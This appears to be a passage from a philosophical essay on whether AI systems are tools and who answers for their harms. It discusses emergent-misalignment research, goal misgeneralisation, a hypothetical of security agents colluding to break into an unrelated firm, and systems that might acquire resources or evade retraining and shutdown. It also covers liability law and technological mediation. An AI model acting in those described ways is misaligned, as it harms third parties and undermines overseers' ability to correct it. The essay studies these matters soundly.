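To find the cause, Wang and colleagues used a second program to break the model's internal activity into about 2.1 million patterns, or features, and searched for those that had become more active after the bad training. In ordinary text, the most influential one usually responds to the speech of morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it in the misbehaving models improved their behaviour. Their explanation is that a model learns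 to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Villainous characters are more likely to give bad advice, so training on bad advice makes the model more likely to imitate them, including in their other bad conduct.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of this misbehaviour in the training text. They found similar features in four models whose settings are public, and by strengthening single features they produced misbehaviour in up to 62% of answers. They then searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected with the features that caused misbehaviour, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. If they are right, some of the misbehaviour comes from text that people wrote only as fiction.

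Other researchers doubt that a change of character is the explanation. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the model is generalising from its new training data, and that the effect fades as prompts become less like those data. They used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how far each of 822 prompts was from the training examples. Across 12 combinations of model and data, prompts further from the examples tended to get less malicious answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73. Models that the researchers had only told to act evil did not show this pattern consistently. Rewriting the training examples from advice to code, or from code to advice, while keeping the content the same roughly halved the effect on average.

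The figure of −0.73 makes the effect look more predictable than it is. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts into groups of up to 20 and compared the groups' averages, which hides much of the variation between individual prompts. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to predict scores for individual questions from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning, and accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation. Another possible cause they discuss is that fine-tuning partly overwrites the model's earlier safety training. In one test, they fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Training on answers that readers had voted down did more harm, but training on even the most popular answers did some, which is hard to explain if only bad advice makes a model act like a villain.

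None of these explanations is generally accepted, and most of the experiments used artificial data. OpenAI's team found that models trained on ordinary human writing became broadly misaligned only when they were already somewhat incoherent or misaligned. Still, emergent misalignment is a much better counterexample to the control claim than AlphaGo. The researchers intended to produce a model that wrote insecure code, but the model also recommended crime. People can trace these malicious answers to the fine-tuning examples and whatever the model had learned before, but not to anyone's intention.

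The follow-up work also shows why people's failure to predict a system's behaviour is a poor test of whether the system is a tool. The effect surprised specialists in early 2025, but by the summer of 2026 they could partly forecast it before training began. This progress did not make GPT-4o any more of a tool. Whether people can predict a behaviour depends on what they know as well as on the system, so a critic's argument from surprise weakens as researchers learn more.

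### When many systems interact

Collective behaviour may be harder to forecast, because it can arise even if every part works as its maker expected. Suppose a company tests a hundred AI agents on computer security tasks, intending each to work alone. The agents find a way to exchange messages, and some of them work together to break into the computers of a firm unrelated to the test.

The company wanted to test the agents' ability to attack computers, but it did not want them to attack that firm or work together. Such an attack would resemble emergent misalignment, because people had created the conditions for something they did not want. Using several agents adds a difficulty, because an engineer who inspected only one might miss the cooperation between them.

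But groups produced outcomes that no member foresaw long before AI. Gunkel cites a 1987 study of 100 shipping accidents, which found that most resulted from complicated coincidences the people involved could rarely have foreseen. Each captain, pilot and harbour office had only part of the information. People conclude from such accidents that a shipping lane needs rules no single ship can supply, not that a ship is more than a means of transport.

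### Johnson's three intentionalities

Deborah Johnson had an answer to surprises of this kind before anyone discovered emergent misalignment. In a 2006 paper, she called computers moral entities, meaning that they matter morally, because people build them for certain purposes and use them in social practices. But she argued that they are not moral agents, because they have no mental states and so no intentions to act. She did not claim that computers are neutral or that their makers always know what they will do.

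On Johnson's account, three kinds of intentionality are at work whenever someone acts with a computer. The designer and the user both have intentions in the ordinary sense. The system has intentionality only in the sense that its functioning directs it at something, as a spam filter is directed at spam. It also has efficacy, the power to make things happen. A spammer, the filter's designer and an office worker all affect which messages the worker reads, but so does the filter, even while all three people are asleep. The system's contribution is real, although she held that the designer's intentionality and efficacy had gone into making the system.

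She applied this to machine learning. Even when an artefact learns, she wrote, "it learns as it was programmed to learn", and designers and users who cannot foresee the result are taking a risk.

Gunkel still counts her among the instrumentalists because she treats computers as instruments of human decision, however independently they behave. In his view, adding a third intentionality changes little if people were always going to be the only moral agents. He adds that even if responsibility is spread over a network of people and devices, somebody still has to decide which parts can answer for what happens and which are mere instruments. Other critics think that her talk of risk overlooks the system's own contribution. Some of them prefer Peter-Paul Verbeek's idea of emergent forms of mediation, which allows a technology to influence people in ways that nobody designed.

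Emergent misalignment shows that both sides are partly right about learning. GPT-4o did learn as it was programmed to learn, since the procedure adjusted its settings to make flawed code more likely. But the procedure did not specify what else the model would learn from this. Describing only how the model learned leaves out what people most want explained, and Johnson's phrase can obscure this omission.

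Johnson's account can accommodate what the model learned, because she gives the system an intentionality of its own. It has more trouble explaining where that intentionality came from. She attributes it to the artefact's designer, which is reasonable for a spam filter that someone wrote by hand. But if Vetter and colleagues are right about the villains, the people who wrote a great many stories also contributed to GPT-4o's behaviour, and they were neither its designers nor its users. Johnson could add them without much difficulty, because they are human too and she said only that computers would always be direct or indirect products of human behaviour, institutions and decisions.

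No discovery about AI could refute that statement, but it proves very little. Johnson's students were also products of human behaviour, institutions and decisions, and they were moral agents. To show that a computer is not a moral agent, she needs her other premise, that it has no mental states and cannot intend anything. Findings about emergent behaviour don't undermine this premise, because a system can surprise its makers without intending to. Gunkel accepts this when he declines to call AlphaGo a moral agent. So his complaint that Johnson protects a privileged place for human beings does not show that she is wrong about present systems. It has more force against her claim that computers can never be moral agents.

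### Side effects and sheepdogs

The critics argue that AI is not a tool because nobody intended some of its behaviour. If that were a good inference, it would also work for other things that people make, such as medicines. Suppose a chemist designs a drug to lower blood pressure, and some patients who take it develop a cough. Nobody designed the drug to cause a cough, and the effect may have surprised researchers in the first trials. It may appear only above a certain dose, or only in patients who also take another drug, when neither drug would cause it alone. The cough can therefore be emergent in close analogues of all four senses, but the drug is still something that a company makes, owns and sells as a means to an end.

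Drugs therefore show that unintended effects are not enough to make something more than a tool. The cough does refute a strict version of the control claim, in which everything a product does can be traced to someone's intention. But people never believed that version about medicines. They expect side effects, so they demand trials before a drug goes on sale and reports of harm afterwards. If the control claim means that people can find out what a product does and change or withdraw it, the cough doesn't refute it, and neither does emergent misalignment as long as developers can detect it and train it away.

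A critic may reply that a cough is a bad comparison because a drug does not learn or choose. Bred animals do both. Suppose a farmer buys a sheepdog from a long line of good herders, and it starts rounding up her grandchildren in the garden. No one bred or trained it to do this. It watches where the children run and heads them off, adapting to each child as it would to a sheep. The dog has every feature that critics attribute to learning systems, since it learns, acts without instructions and does things its breeders never wanted, yet it still belongs to the farmer and works for her.

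Many people would rightly object to calling a herding dog a mere tool, because it can be frightened, hurt or happy. They would owe it just as much if it obeyed perfectly and never surprised anyone, and they would owe an unpredictable lawn mower nothing for being unpredictable. Gunkel compares the household robot Jibo with the family dog. The comparison works for how people behave towards the robot, but it doesn't show that surprising behaviour makes the robot more than a tool, because a dog doesn't have to be unpredictable to be more than a tool.

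### Does the pursuit of goals make a difference?

The dog also differs from the drug in a way that matters more for control. A doctor can stop the cough by blocking the pathway that causes it, but if the farmer shuts the gate, the dog may go round by the orchard. A system that adapts its behaviour to reach a goal can find ways past a precaution, including ways that the person who took it never thought of.

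In *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (2025), Willem Fourie, a South African scholar of data science, proposes an explanation for why AI systems do things nobody asked for. He begins with Aristotle's distinction between natural things and artefacts. An oak grows and reproduces because of what it is, whereas a bed is for sleeping on only because a carpenter gave it that purpose. AI systems are artefacts in this sense, however complex they are, because people give them their purposes through design, training and use.

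An imposed end still makes certain means necessary. Aristotle called this hypothetical necessity. If there is to be a house, for example, there must be bricks and beams. Likewise, if people train a system to carry out long plans and then run it where computing power is scarce, it may need to get more computing power to carry out its plan, even if nobody wrote "acquire resources" into the program. Fourie argues that this kind of behaviour is not a malfunction, and that people should expect to manage it by limiting what a system can do and how far ahead it plans, instead of hoping to remove it like a bug.

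Fourie distinguishes between accidents and unintended behaviour that follows from a system's goal. His example of an accident, borrowed from Aristotle, is a man who goes to market for vegetables and happens to meet someone who owes him money. Similarly, two AI systems from different companies may interact in a way that neither company designed for and that no one could have predicted by analysing either system's goal. The distinction is useful because the two call for different precautions. People can predict that a long-running agent will tend to need resources, but they can do little about accidents except watch for them and limit the damage. Fourie acknowledges that there is so far limited empirical evidence that AI systems have goals such as acquiring resources.

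If Fourie is right, a system can use unintended means and still be an artefact with a human purpose, so adaptive behaviour alone does not take it out of the class of tools. A guided missile changes course to follow its target, and it is still a weapon. But his account is less convincing about unintended ends. He mentions research on goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent but pursues something other than what its designers rewarded. For example, designers might reward a program for reaching a coin that always lies at the right-hand end of a maze, and the program learns to run to the right. When they move the coin, the program runs skilfully past it. The designers imposed the end of getting the coin, but the program pursues a different one. Fourie can say that the training imposed this other end, but then "imposed" no longer means that any person chose it.

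Critics have a stronger argument here than in any of the earlier cases. If instrumentalism is the view that a technology serves human ends, a program that competently pursues an end no human has is, in that respect, not doing what a tool does. A defender can answer that it is a bad tool, as a clock that runs fast is a bad clock. That answer is fair while people can notice the error and retrain the program or switch it off. It would be strained for a system that reliably evaded their attempts to do so, because "tool" would then describe what its makers had hoped for and not how anyone could use it.

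Emergent misalignment is not yet a case of this kind. In the main experiments, the models wrote malicious answers but did not pursue malicious projects, and a little further training corrected them. The imagined agents that broke into another firm's computers would come closer, since they adapted their behaviour in ways their developer did not want. But if they broke in to score well on the company's test, they would still be serving a human end by unintended means, as Fourie describes.

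People therefore have reason to be more cautious with a system that pursues goals than with drugs, whose side effects do not change in response to the trial. But pursuing goals does not give the system moral claims, just as it gives the missile none. Even if nobody could control a system, that would not make it an agent that someone could reasonably blame, any more than it makes a forest fire one.

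## Who answers for harm that no one foresaw?

People blame nobody for a forest fire started by lightning, but they do blame a camper who leaves his fire burning in dry weather, even though he had no idea which trees would burn. Someone who accepts the answerability claim expects to find a person or an organisation behind the harm an AI system does, as with the camper. But in 2004 Andreas Matthias, of the University of Kassel's computing centre, argued that learning machines would cause more and more harm for which people could not justly blame anyone.

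### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, begins with much the same rule for ordinary machines that Bryson relies on: the operator is responsible for a machine that works as specified, and the manufacturer for one that doesn't. The operating manual marks the boundary because the operator can learn from it what the machine will do, and so control it. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

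Matthias explains this practice by a general condition. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knows the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives in the light of them. He then argues that learning machines make the condition impossible to meet:

1. People can justly hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if she had enough knowledge of its behaviour and enough control over it.
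2. A machine that learns while it works changes the rules it acts on, and what it learns depends on surroundings that its manufacturer cannot predict.
3. So the manufacturer cannot foresee or control what the machine will do in a particular case, and no manual can give the operator that control.
4. Therefore people cannot justly hold anyone responsible for some of the harm that such machines do.

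He thought society could either give up these machines, which he considered unrealistic, or find a new way to deal with the gap in morality and law.

One of his examples is an elevator system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the best possible, but not that an elevator will come for this man. In another, an advanced version of Sony's robot dog AIBO learns that galloping saves its battery and runs into a small child, though neither Sony nor the child's parents chose to make it gallop.

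Premise 2 rests on an account of how programming has changed. Engineers could read and correct each rule in older expert systems, but they can find out what a neural network has learned only by testing it. A system that learns by trial and error while in use also has to make mistakes to improve, so engineers cannot remove them all in advance. This last point applies less directly to most of today's chatbots, because developers usually fix a model's settings before release and can test the same model that people will use, though they cannot test every conversation.

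The weak point is the phrase "enough knowledge" in premise 1. Matthias shows that the manufacturer cannot foresee the particular act, but the camper could not foresee which trees would burn either. To blame him for carelessness, people need only show that he should have foreseen that kind of harm. In a footnote, Matthias allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning elevators without a proper warning, but he calls this a different point and adds that there may have been no safer system to sell. In another footnote, he dismisses statistics, such as a finding that 97% of elevators run close to their best performance, because they guarantee nothing about a single case. But someone would need that kind of statistic to judge whether the manufacturer took a reasonable risk.

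### How Microsoft answered for Tay

Microsoft's chatbot Tay was a real example of the kind of machine Matthias described, since it kept learning after its release. Gunkel recounts the two different answers the company gave after Tay posted bigoted remarks in March 2016. A spokesperson first told news organisations that Tay was as much a social and cultural experiment as a technical one, and that some users had made a coordinated effort to abuse it. Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, a vice-president of Microsoft Research, apologised for "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets", which he said did not represent the company or how it had designed Tay.

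Gunkel finds both answers unsatisfying. The spokesperson blamed the public. Peter Lee took responsibility only for failing to anticipate the outcome, and treated Tay as the source of the remarks. Gunkel compares the company to a parent apologising for a badly behaved teenager.

This is fair to the spokesperson, though the users who set out to corrupt Tay deserved some blame. It is harsh on Peter Lee. When nobody intended a harm, an apology is usually for failing to foresee it. A restaurant that gives its customers food poisoning can apologise without claiming that it meant to. Lee also wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a critical oversight about this one. So the company had foreseen the kind of harm, and Tay is a poor example of a harm that nobody could have foreseen.

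It is a better example of a missing explanation. Dave Lee's BBC report on the apology, *Tay*, quotes Microsoft as taking "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time". The report adds that the company did not explain exactly what the vulnerability was, so the public learned very little about what had gone wrong.

### Is it wrong to release an unpredictable system?

Johnson remarks that designers who cannot foresee a system's behaviour are taking a risk. This suggests a simple reply to Matthias, which is that people can blame the designers for taking that risk. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, similarly hold that technologists can foresee some, though not all, of what their work will lead to, and that this gives them some responsibility. They add that the best time to use this foresight is early, when developers can still decide not to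 build the technology.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, give examples of blameworthy decisions of this kind. A military commander deploys a weapon he knows is unpredictable, and it unlawfully kills civilians. A car company manager puts a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough. Neither is excused by having failed to foresee the particular harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are less sure that the developers of such systems are to blame, since developers often have less say in whether to use them.

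The reply works only when the risk was unreasonable. Matthias describes a program that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images, for use in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant accepting more false alarms. Suppose it tells a healthy woman that she has cancer, and she spends her savings on travel to a distant hospital. If the alternative was no diagnosis at all, releasing the program may well have been right, and then she has nobody to blame. But the designers did decide which kind of error to risk, and they can explain that choice to her even if they cannot explain why the program got her case wrong.

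Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in 2016 that people already accept some harm for which nobody is to blame. Bridges, for example, sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci report the argument, society has a duty to reduce the total risk from a technology and a duty to minimise the risk to each person. If engineers keep the failure rate as low as technically feasible, and using the technology fulfils both duties, some accidents will be nobody's fault, and this is not a moral problem.

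Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that some such harm is tolerable. But they object that the comparison with bridges assumes we know what reasonable care in building an AI system would be, which is still disputed. They also object to letting engineers set the standard, because engineers may honestly think they did all that anyone could expect when a properly informed public would disagree. English courts once relied heavily on doctors' opinions of what counted as proper treatment, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a trend away from leaving that judgement entirely to the profession.

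Their objection shows that someone has to set a standard of care, but not that blame is impossible until then. A company that skips safety tests to meet a launch date clearly acts badly, even without a settled standard. It is harder to judge a company that tested carefully with methods later found to have missed something.

### Blame, explanation and compensation

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that Matthias described only one of several problems. They distinguish four gaps:

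- In a culpability gap, someone's wrong behaviour leads to harm, but everyone involved has a legitimate excuse.
- In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain their own decisions to one another. For example, a doctor cannot tell her patient the reasons for a diagnosis that she reached with an AI system.
- In a public accountability gap, citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body, perhaps because a private contractor wrote the software and will not disclose how it works.
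- In an active responsibility gap, the people who build or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to carry it out.

Several of these gaps existed before machines could learn. Large bureaucracies also produce harm through many small contributions, a difficulty that political theorists call the problem of many hands. Better technical explanations would not close all the gaps. An investigator might work out after six months why a car swerved, even though nobody could have predicted it.

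The answerability claim is easier to assess if we separate three things that people may owe after a harm: accepting blame, explaining what happened and compensating the victim. Often no single party does all three. For example, an insurer compensates the victim without being to blame, while a bankrupt person may deserve blame but be unable to pay.

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that people can owe an explanation even when they did nothing wrong. He uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck alone. Nobody should blame the driver, but people would be appalled if he shrugged and drove on, saying the accident had nothing to do with him. Kiener proposes that a person must answer for a harm if she caused it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, whether or not she was at fault. He calls this strict moral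 answerability.

Kiener takes his argument from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason to do something does not disappear when someone fails to do it. A father who fails to take his children to the beach today should take them tomorrow or, if he can't, make it up to them in some other way. The driver had a duty to guard against hitting pedestrians. He can no longer keep this child safe, so the next best thing is to acknowledge his part in the death, explain it, and assure the parents that he had taken care. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of what people expect from the driver, not as a proof.

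He then replaces the lorry with a self-driving car. Carol wrote its software, which speeds the car up when the road looks clear but occasionally mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, and neither person was at fault. On Kiener's account, both must answer for the whole crash, because each person's responsibility does not shrink as more people share it. The testers, regulators and safety consultants who contributed must answer too. Kiener concludes that AI produces an abundance of responsible people, and that the real difficulty is dealing with so many.

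His account sensibly limits who has to answer for harm. The people who wrote the stories from which GPT-4o learned how villains talk may have helped cause its bad advice, but they would not have to answer for it because they had no duty to guard against what a chatbot might say.

It is less clear how much the victim gains. The lorry driver can tell the parents what he saw and did. Carol can describe her tests, but she may not know why the software misread the fog. Kiener accepts this because he does not think that answering requires a sophisticated report. In a clear case, "I did my best, but I failed" may be enough. Someone who hears this from fifty people still does not know why the car sped up. So Kiener gives a good reason to think that somebody owes the victim a response whenever someone with a duty to guard against the harm helped to cause it, but that response may not explain why the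 harm happened.

### Is there a gap at all?

In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman sorts philosophers' replies to responsibility gaps into three groups. Some doubt that technology creates such gaps, some accept that it does but are not troubled, and others think people should be concerned.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) rejects both the pessimists who would halt the development of AI and the optimists who look for ways to bridge the responsibility gap, because both assume that the gap exists. He argues that our practices of holding others responsible are flexible enough to accommodate new technologies. That is plausible if he means that people will learn to demand audits and incident reports, but they would then be closing a gap by changing their practices, which is what Matthias asked for. If he means that people will treat the machine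 itself as responsible, switching it off would punish no one, and companies would have the excuse that Bryson fears.

Those who accept the gap without worrying can point to an example in Matthias's own essay. He describes a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio, with a 20-minute delay, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is responsible, society bears the cost, and Matthias sees no difficulty in this. He then imagines that the vehicle steers itself, using what it has learned about the terrain, and again falls into a hole. If people can accept the first loss as an accident, Matthias needs to explain why they cannot accept the second.

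Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that when the people who design and run a system can regularly avoid blame for its wrong behaviour, they have less incentive to make it safe. Losing a rover now and then does little harm, but a whole industry that can regularly avoid blame could do a great deal. They also cite John Danaher's observation that people who want someone to blame, but can find nobody suitable, may look for a scapegoat.

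A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 shows how this might happen. An Uber test car in automated mode, with a human operator on board, struck and killed a pedestrian after its sensing system failed. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but they charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticise the narrow idea of control behind such an outcome, which assigns responsibility to whoever sits nearest the controls. The operator may have deserved blame, but the company had decided to test the car on a public road and rely on one person to watch it, and a criminal case against her alone could not fully examine those decisions.

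One proposal is to design the whole arrangement of people and machines so that, for each important action, at least one person understands what the system can and cannot do. That person must also know that others may hold her responsible, and be able to carry out the role. A bored monitor with two seconds to react would not qualify, even if a form named her as the responsible person.

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argued in 2023 that the worry about blame is misplaced, because a harm that a machine causes is either blameless, which leaves no blame to assign, or the indirect fault of designers, manufacturers or regulators, who can be blamed. They see the real danger as a control gap, in which a machine has less control over its own behaviour than it would need for its risks to be acceptable. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) also treats the usual concept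 of a responsibility gap as defective, and proposes replacing it with two concepts, one about knowledge and one about a misalignment of control.

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp are largely right about blame. Matthias shows that people sometimes cannot justly blame anyone, but not that they ought to be able to in those cases. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's argument also draws attention to what developers can do before anyone gets hurt. It is less useful to the injured child's parents, who may accept that the robot dog's gallop was nobody's fault and still want to know why it galloped and who will pay the hospital bill.

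### Liability for animals

Lawmakers have long had to decide who pays when property acts unpredictably, because people own animals. Under England's Animals Act 1971, a tiger's keeper must pay for the damage it does, however carefully he caged it, unless he has a defence, such as that the victim was entirely at fault. This is strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault. A dog's keeper is strictly liable only under certain conditions. One is that he knew of the characteristic that made the dog dangerous, though he need not have foreseen the particular bite.

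German law instead distinguishes pets from working animals. The keeper of a pet must compensate people it injures even if he was careful. The keeper of a domestic animal that serves his work or livelihood can escape liability by showing that he supervised it with proper care. So if a sheepdog knocked down a neighbour's child, the farmer might not have to pay, but a family whose pet did the same would.

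These rules show that the law can hold an owner responsible for behaviour he neither chose nor foresaw. He is responsible because he took on a creature that acts for itself and because he is better placed than a passer-by to restrain it or insure against the harm it does, and neither reason implies that he did anything wrong.

The analogy with a dog owner's liability fits AI imperfectly. A dog usually has one keeper, who feeds it, trains it and decides where it goes. Several parties share these powers over a chatbot, and the user may know least about the product. A flaw in a model may also appear in every product that uses it, whereas a dog's dangerous habit threatens only the people near it. Both differences are reasons to put more of the burden on the developer than the analogy suggests.

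### The European rules for products that learn

The European Union has done roughly that in its new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, which will apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Under the 1985 directive it replaces, it was unclear whether software counted as a product. The new directive expressly includes software, except free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

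An injured person must show that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court deciding this must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after release. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

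This almost directly answers Matthias. If the galloping robot dog were a new product on sale in the EU in 2027, Sony could not escape liability just by pointing out that the dog had taught itself to gallop. The parents would not have to prove that Sony was careless. If technical complexity made the defect or its effect excessively difficult to prove, a court could presume either, as long as the parents showed that it was likely.

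But under the directive, manufacturers can generally defend themselves by showing that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under their control, although member states may restrict this defence. A company's own ignorance of the defect is not enough. The defence still leaves some harm uncompensated in the case that interested Matthias, where nobody could have known.

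The damage covered by the directive is also limited to death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination as such. Neither the executive who missed his meeting nor the carers whom the ranking program marked down would get compensation under it, though the carers might have a claim under discrimination law.

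### Two chatbots in court

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The airline's policy, on another page of the website, did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including fees and interest. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which it called "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether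 it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

The decision supports the answerability claim, but its relevance to the gap is limited. The tribunal held Air Canada liable for fault because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Any airline can foresee that a chatbot might misstate its policies. Air Canada also gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the case does not show how a court would treat a careful company whose learning system did something unexpected.

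Megan Garcia filed *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in a federal court in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to chatbots on the Character.AI app, died by suicide. She sued the company behind the app, the app's founders and Google. She alleged, among other things, that the app's design was defective and that the defendants had failed to warn users of its dangers. The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the chatbots' words were protected speech.

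In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims continue. She was not prepared at that stage to hold that the app's output was speech. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in its output. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle. No jury decided whether the app was defective, whether it caused the death or what the company should have foreseen.

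### Is paying the same as answering?

The Garcia settlement shows the difference. A family that settles may get compensation sooner and avoid a painful trial, but it may never get a public explanation, and other families do not learn whether a court would have found the design at fault.

Liability without fault could widen the difference between paying for harm and answering for it. Suppose governments put a small tax on AI subscriptions and used the money to compensate anyone an AI system injured, without asking how the injury happened. Victims would be compensated, but no one would have answered for the harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that lawmakers who concentrate on who pays may neglect who is responsible and how to prevent the next harm. They add that a rich company may treat compensation as an ordinary expense, and that liability rules do nothing about reckless conduct until it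 causes harm that someone can prove.

Most strict liability does more than a fund does, however. It singles out the keeper who chose to have the tiger or the company that chose to sell the product, and gives them a reason to prevent the harm. Under the new directive, a court can also order a manufacturer to disclose evidence once a claimant has made a plausible case. A company that wants to show its product was safe must then describe how it designed and tested the product, so a claim for money can also produce an explanation.

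Whether this rescues the answerability claim depends on what its defender means by answering. If it means that someone is to blame for every harm, the claim is false even for hammers, since a hammer's head may fly off because of a flaw in the steel that no inspection could have found. If it means owing the victim an explanation or compensation, the claim can still be true even if Matthias is right that people must attribute some errors to the machine itself and not to its designer or operator. The machine still cannot apologise sincerely, and it has no money to pay compensation unless the law gives it some.

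The claim then depends partly on the arrangements people make. A volunteer may publish a model for free, and a stranger may alter it and use it in a way that injures someone. If the stranger disappears, the victim may find that the volunteer falls outside the directive and broke no duty of care. No responsibility has passed to a machine in such a case, but the victim may have nobody to hold to account.

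## Can a tool change its user's moral choices?

A robot dog that knocks over a child harms the child directly. An AI system can also affect people indirectly, by changing how its user decides to treat them. Anyone who accepts the passivity claim will think this unlikely, since on that view the system only serves ends its user already has.

Suppose the man who asks a chatbot about his ageing father comes away with a different plan. He may have learned of a home-care service, which gives him a new means to an end he already had. He may have wanted to hand over the work all along, and can now tell his sister that he took advice, which gives him an excuse. Or he may now care more about his own career, and less about his father's wishes, than he did before the conversation. His ends have changed only in the last case, so only that case directly contradicts the passivity claim.

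Philosophers were arguing about such mediation long before chatbots, with guns, pens and hospital scanners as their examples.

### Latour's gunman

Bruno Latour developed his version in *On Technical Mediation* (1994) and returned to it in *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans* (1999). He sets the gun lobby's slogan, which Pitt endorsed, against that of campaigners for gun control, who say that guns kill people and so suggest that a gun can turn a good citizen into a criminal. Latour thinks that neither side fully believes its slogan, and he describes a shooting in a way that fits neither:

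1. A man has a goal, such as hurting someone who has made him angry.
2. Something stands in his way. Perhaps he isn't strong enough.
3. He takes a detour and picks up a gun.
4. The man with the gun now pursues some goal, which may or may not be the one he started with.

If a man with a gun goes back to his original goal, the gun was only a tool. But Latour thinks a new goal often emerges, so that a man who only wanted to injure someone now wants to kill. Latour calls this change "translation" and concludes that the one who acts is a new actor made up of both man and gun, rather than either alone.

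He likewise describes a gun that someone is pointing at a screaming person as a different thing from a gun in a drawer. He calls this equal treatment of people and things the principle of symmetry, and uses "actant" for anything, human or not, that contributes to an action. By the same reasoning, he holds that it is the US Air Force that flies, rather than its B-52 bombers.

Latour writes that the actants must share responsibility for what happens. His argument supports only the weaker conclusion that an explanation of the shooting is incomplete if it leaves out the gun. A court can accept that and still convict only the man. If "responsibility" means blame, Latour's claim fails because it leaves no person to blame. A murderer could point to his weapon, and a car company could point to its software. Latour does allow people to name one actor as the prime mover, but his symmetry between people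 and things gives them no reason to name the man.

The idea that a tool can change its user's goal does not depend on symmetry, and it matters more than symmetry does for the passivity claim. But Latour only illustrates the idea and gives no evidence that holding a gun makes angry people want to kill. The man in his story might have wanted to kill from the start and lacked a way to do it.

### Verbeek on prenatal ultrasound

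Peter-Paul Verbeek keeps the idea of mediation but drops the symmetry between people and things. He builds on the work of the American philosopher Don Ihde, who studied how instruments affect what people perceive and do. In one of Ihde's examples, people writing with a fountain pen go slowly enough to think over each sentence, whereas a word processor makes it easy to revise afterwards. Each tool favours a way of writing without forcing anyone to adopt it. Ihde also described "hermeneutic" relations, in which a device produces a representation that people have to interpret, as astronomers interpret what a radio telescope detects.

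Verbeek (2008), in *Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality*, applies this to the scans that Dutch clinics offered every pregnant woman at 10 to 12 weeks and at 20 weeks. Couples usually look forward to a scan as a first glimpse of their child. Verbeek argues that the scan also changes what the fetus is to them and what they have to decide.

The scan presents the fetus as a person. At 11 weeks it is about 8.5 centimetres long, but on the screen it can look as big as a newborn baby and seems to float free of its mother's body. Later the parents may learn its sex and start to call it by name. The scan also presents the fetus as a patient. Software measures its body, including the fold at the back of its neck, and the doctor uses the result to estimate the risk of Down's syndrome.

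The scan in turn gives the parents a decision to make, so that, as Verbeek puts it, "expecting a child" becomes "choosing a child". Dutch law allowed abortion, under certain conditions, until the 24th week, so a defect found at 20 weeks left them time to choose. Declining the scan is also a choice, and other people may think it irresponsible.

The early scan only estimates the risk of Down's syndrome. To be certain, the parents need amniocentesis, a test of the fluid around the fetus, which Verbeek says causes a miscarriage in about 1 case in 250. If 1,000 women whose scans show a risk of 1 in 500 have the test, it will detect the syndrome in about two pregnancies and cause about four miscarriages. Verbeek infers that many parents who accept such odds care more about avoiding a child with Down's syndrome than about losing a healthy one, even if they have never thought of it that way.

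He does not think ultrasound pushes everyone towards abortion. It may discourage some parents from it by strengthening their attachment to the fetus, and anti-abortion campaigners use the images for this reason. *Seeing, Feeling, Doing* examines laws that require a woman to have a scan and see the images before an abortion, on the presumption that seeing the fetus affects how she might act towards it.

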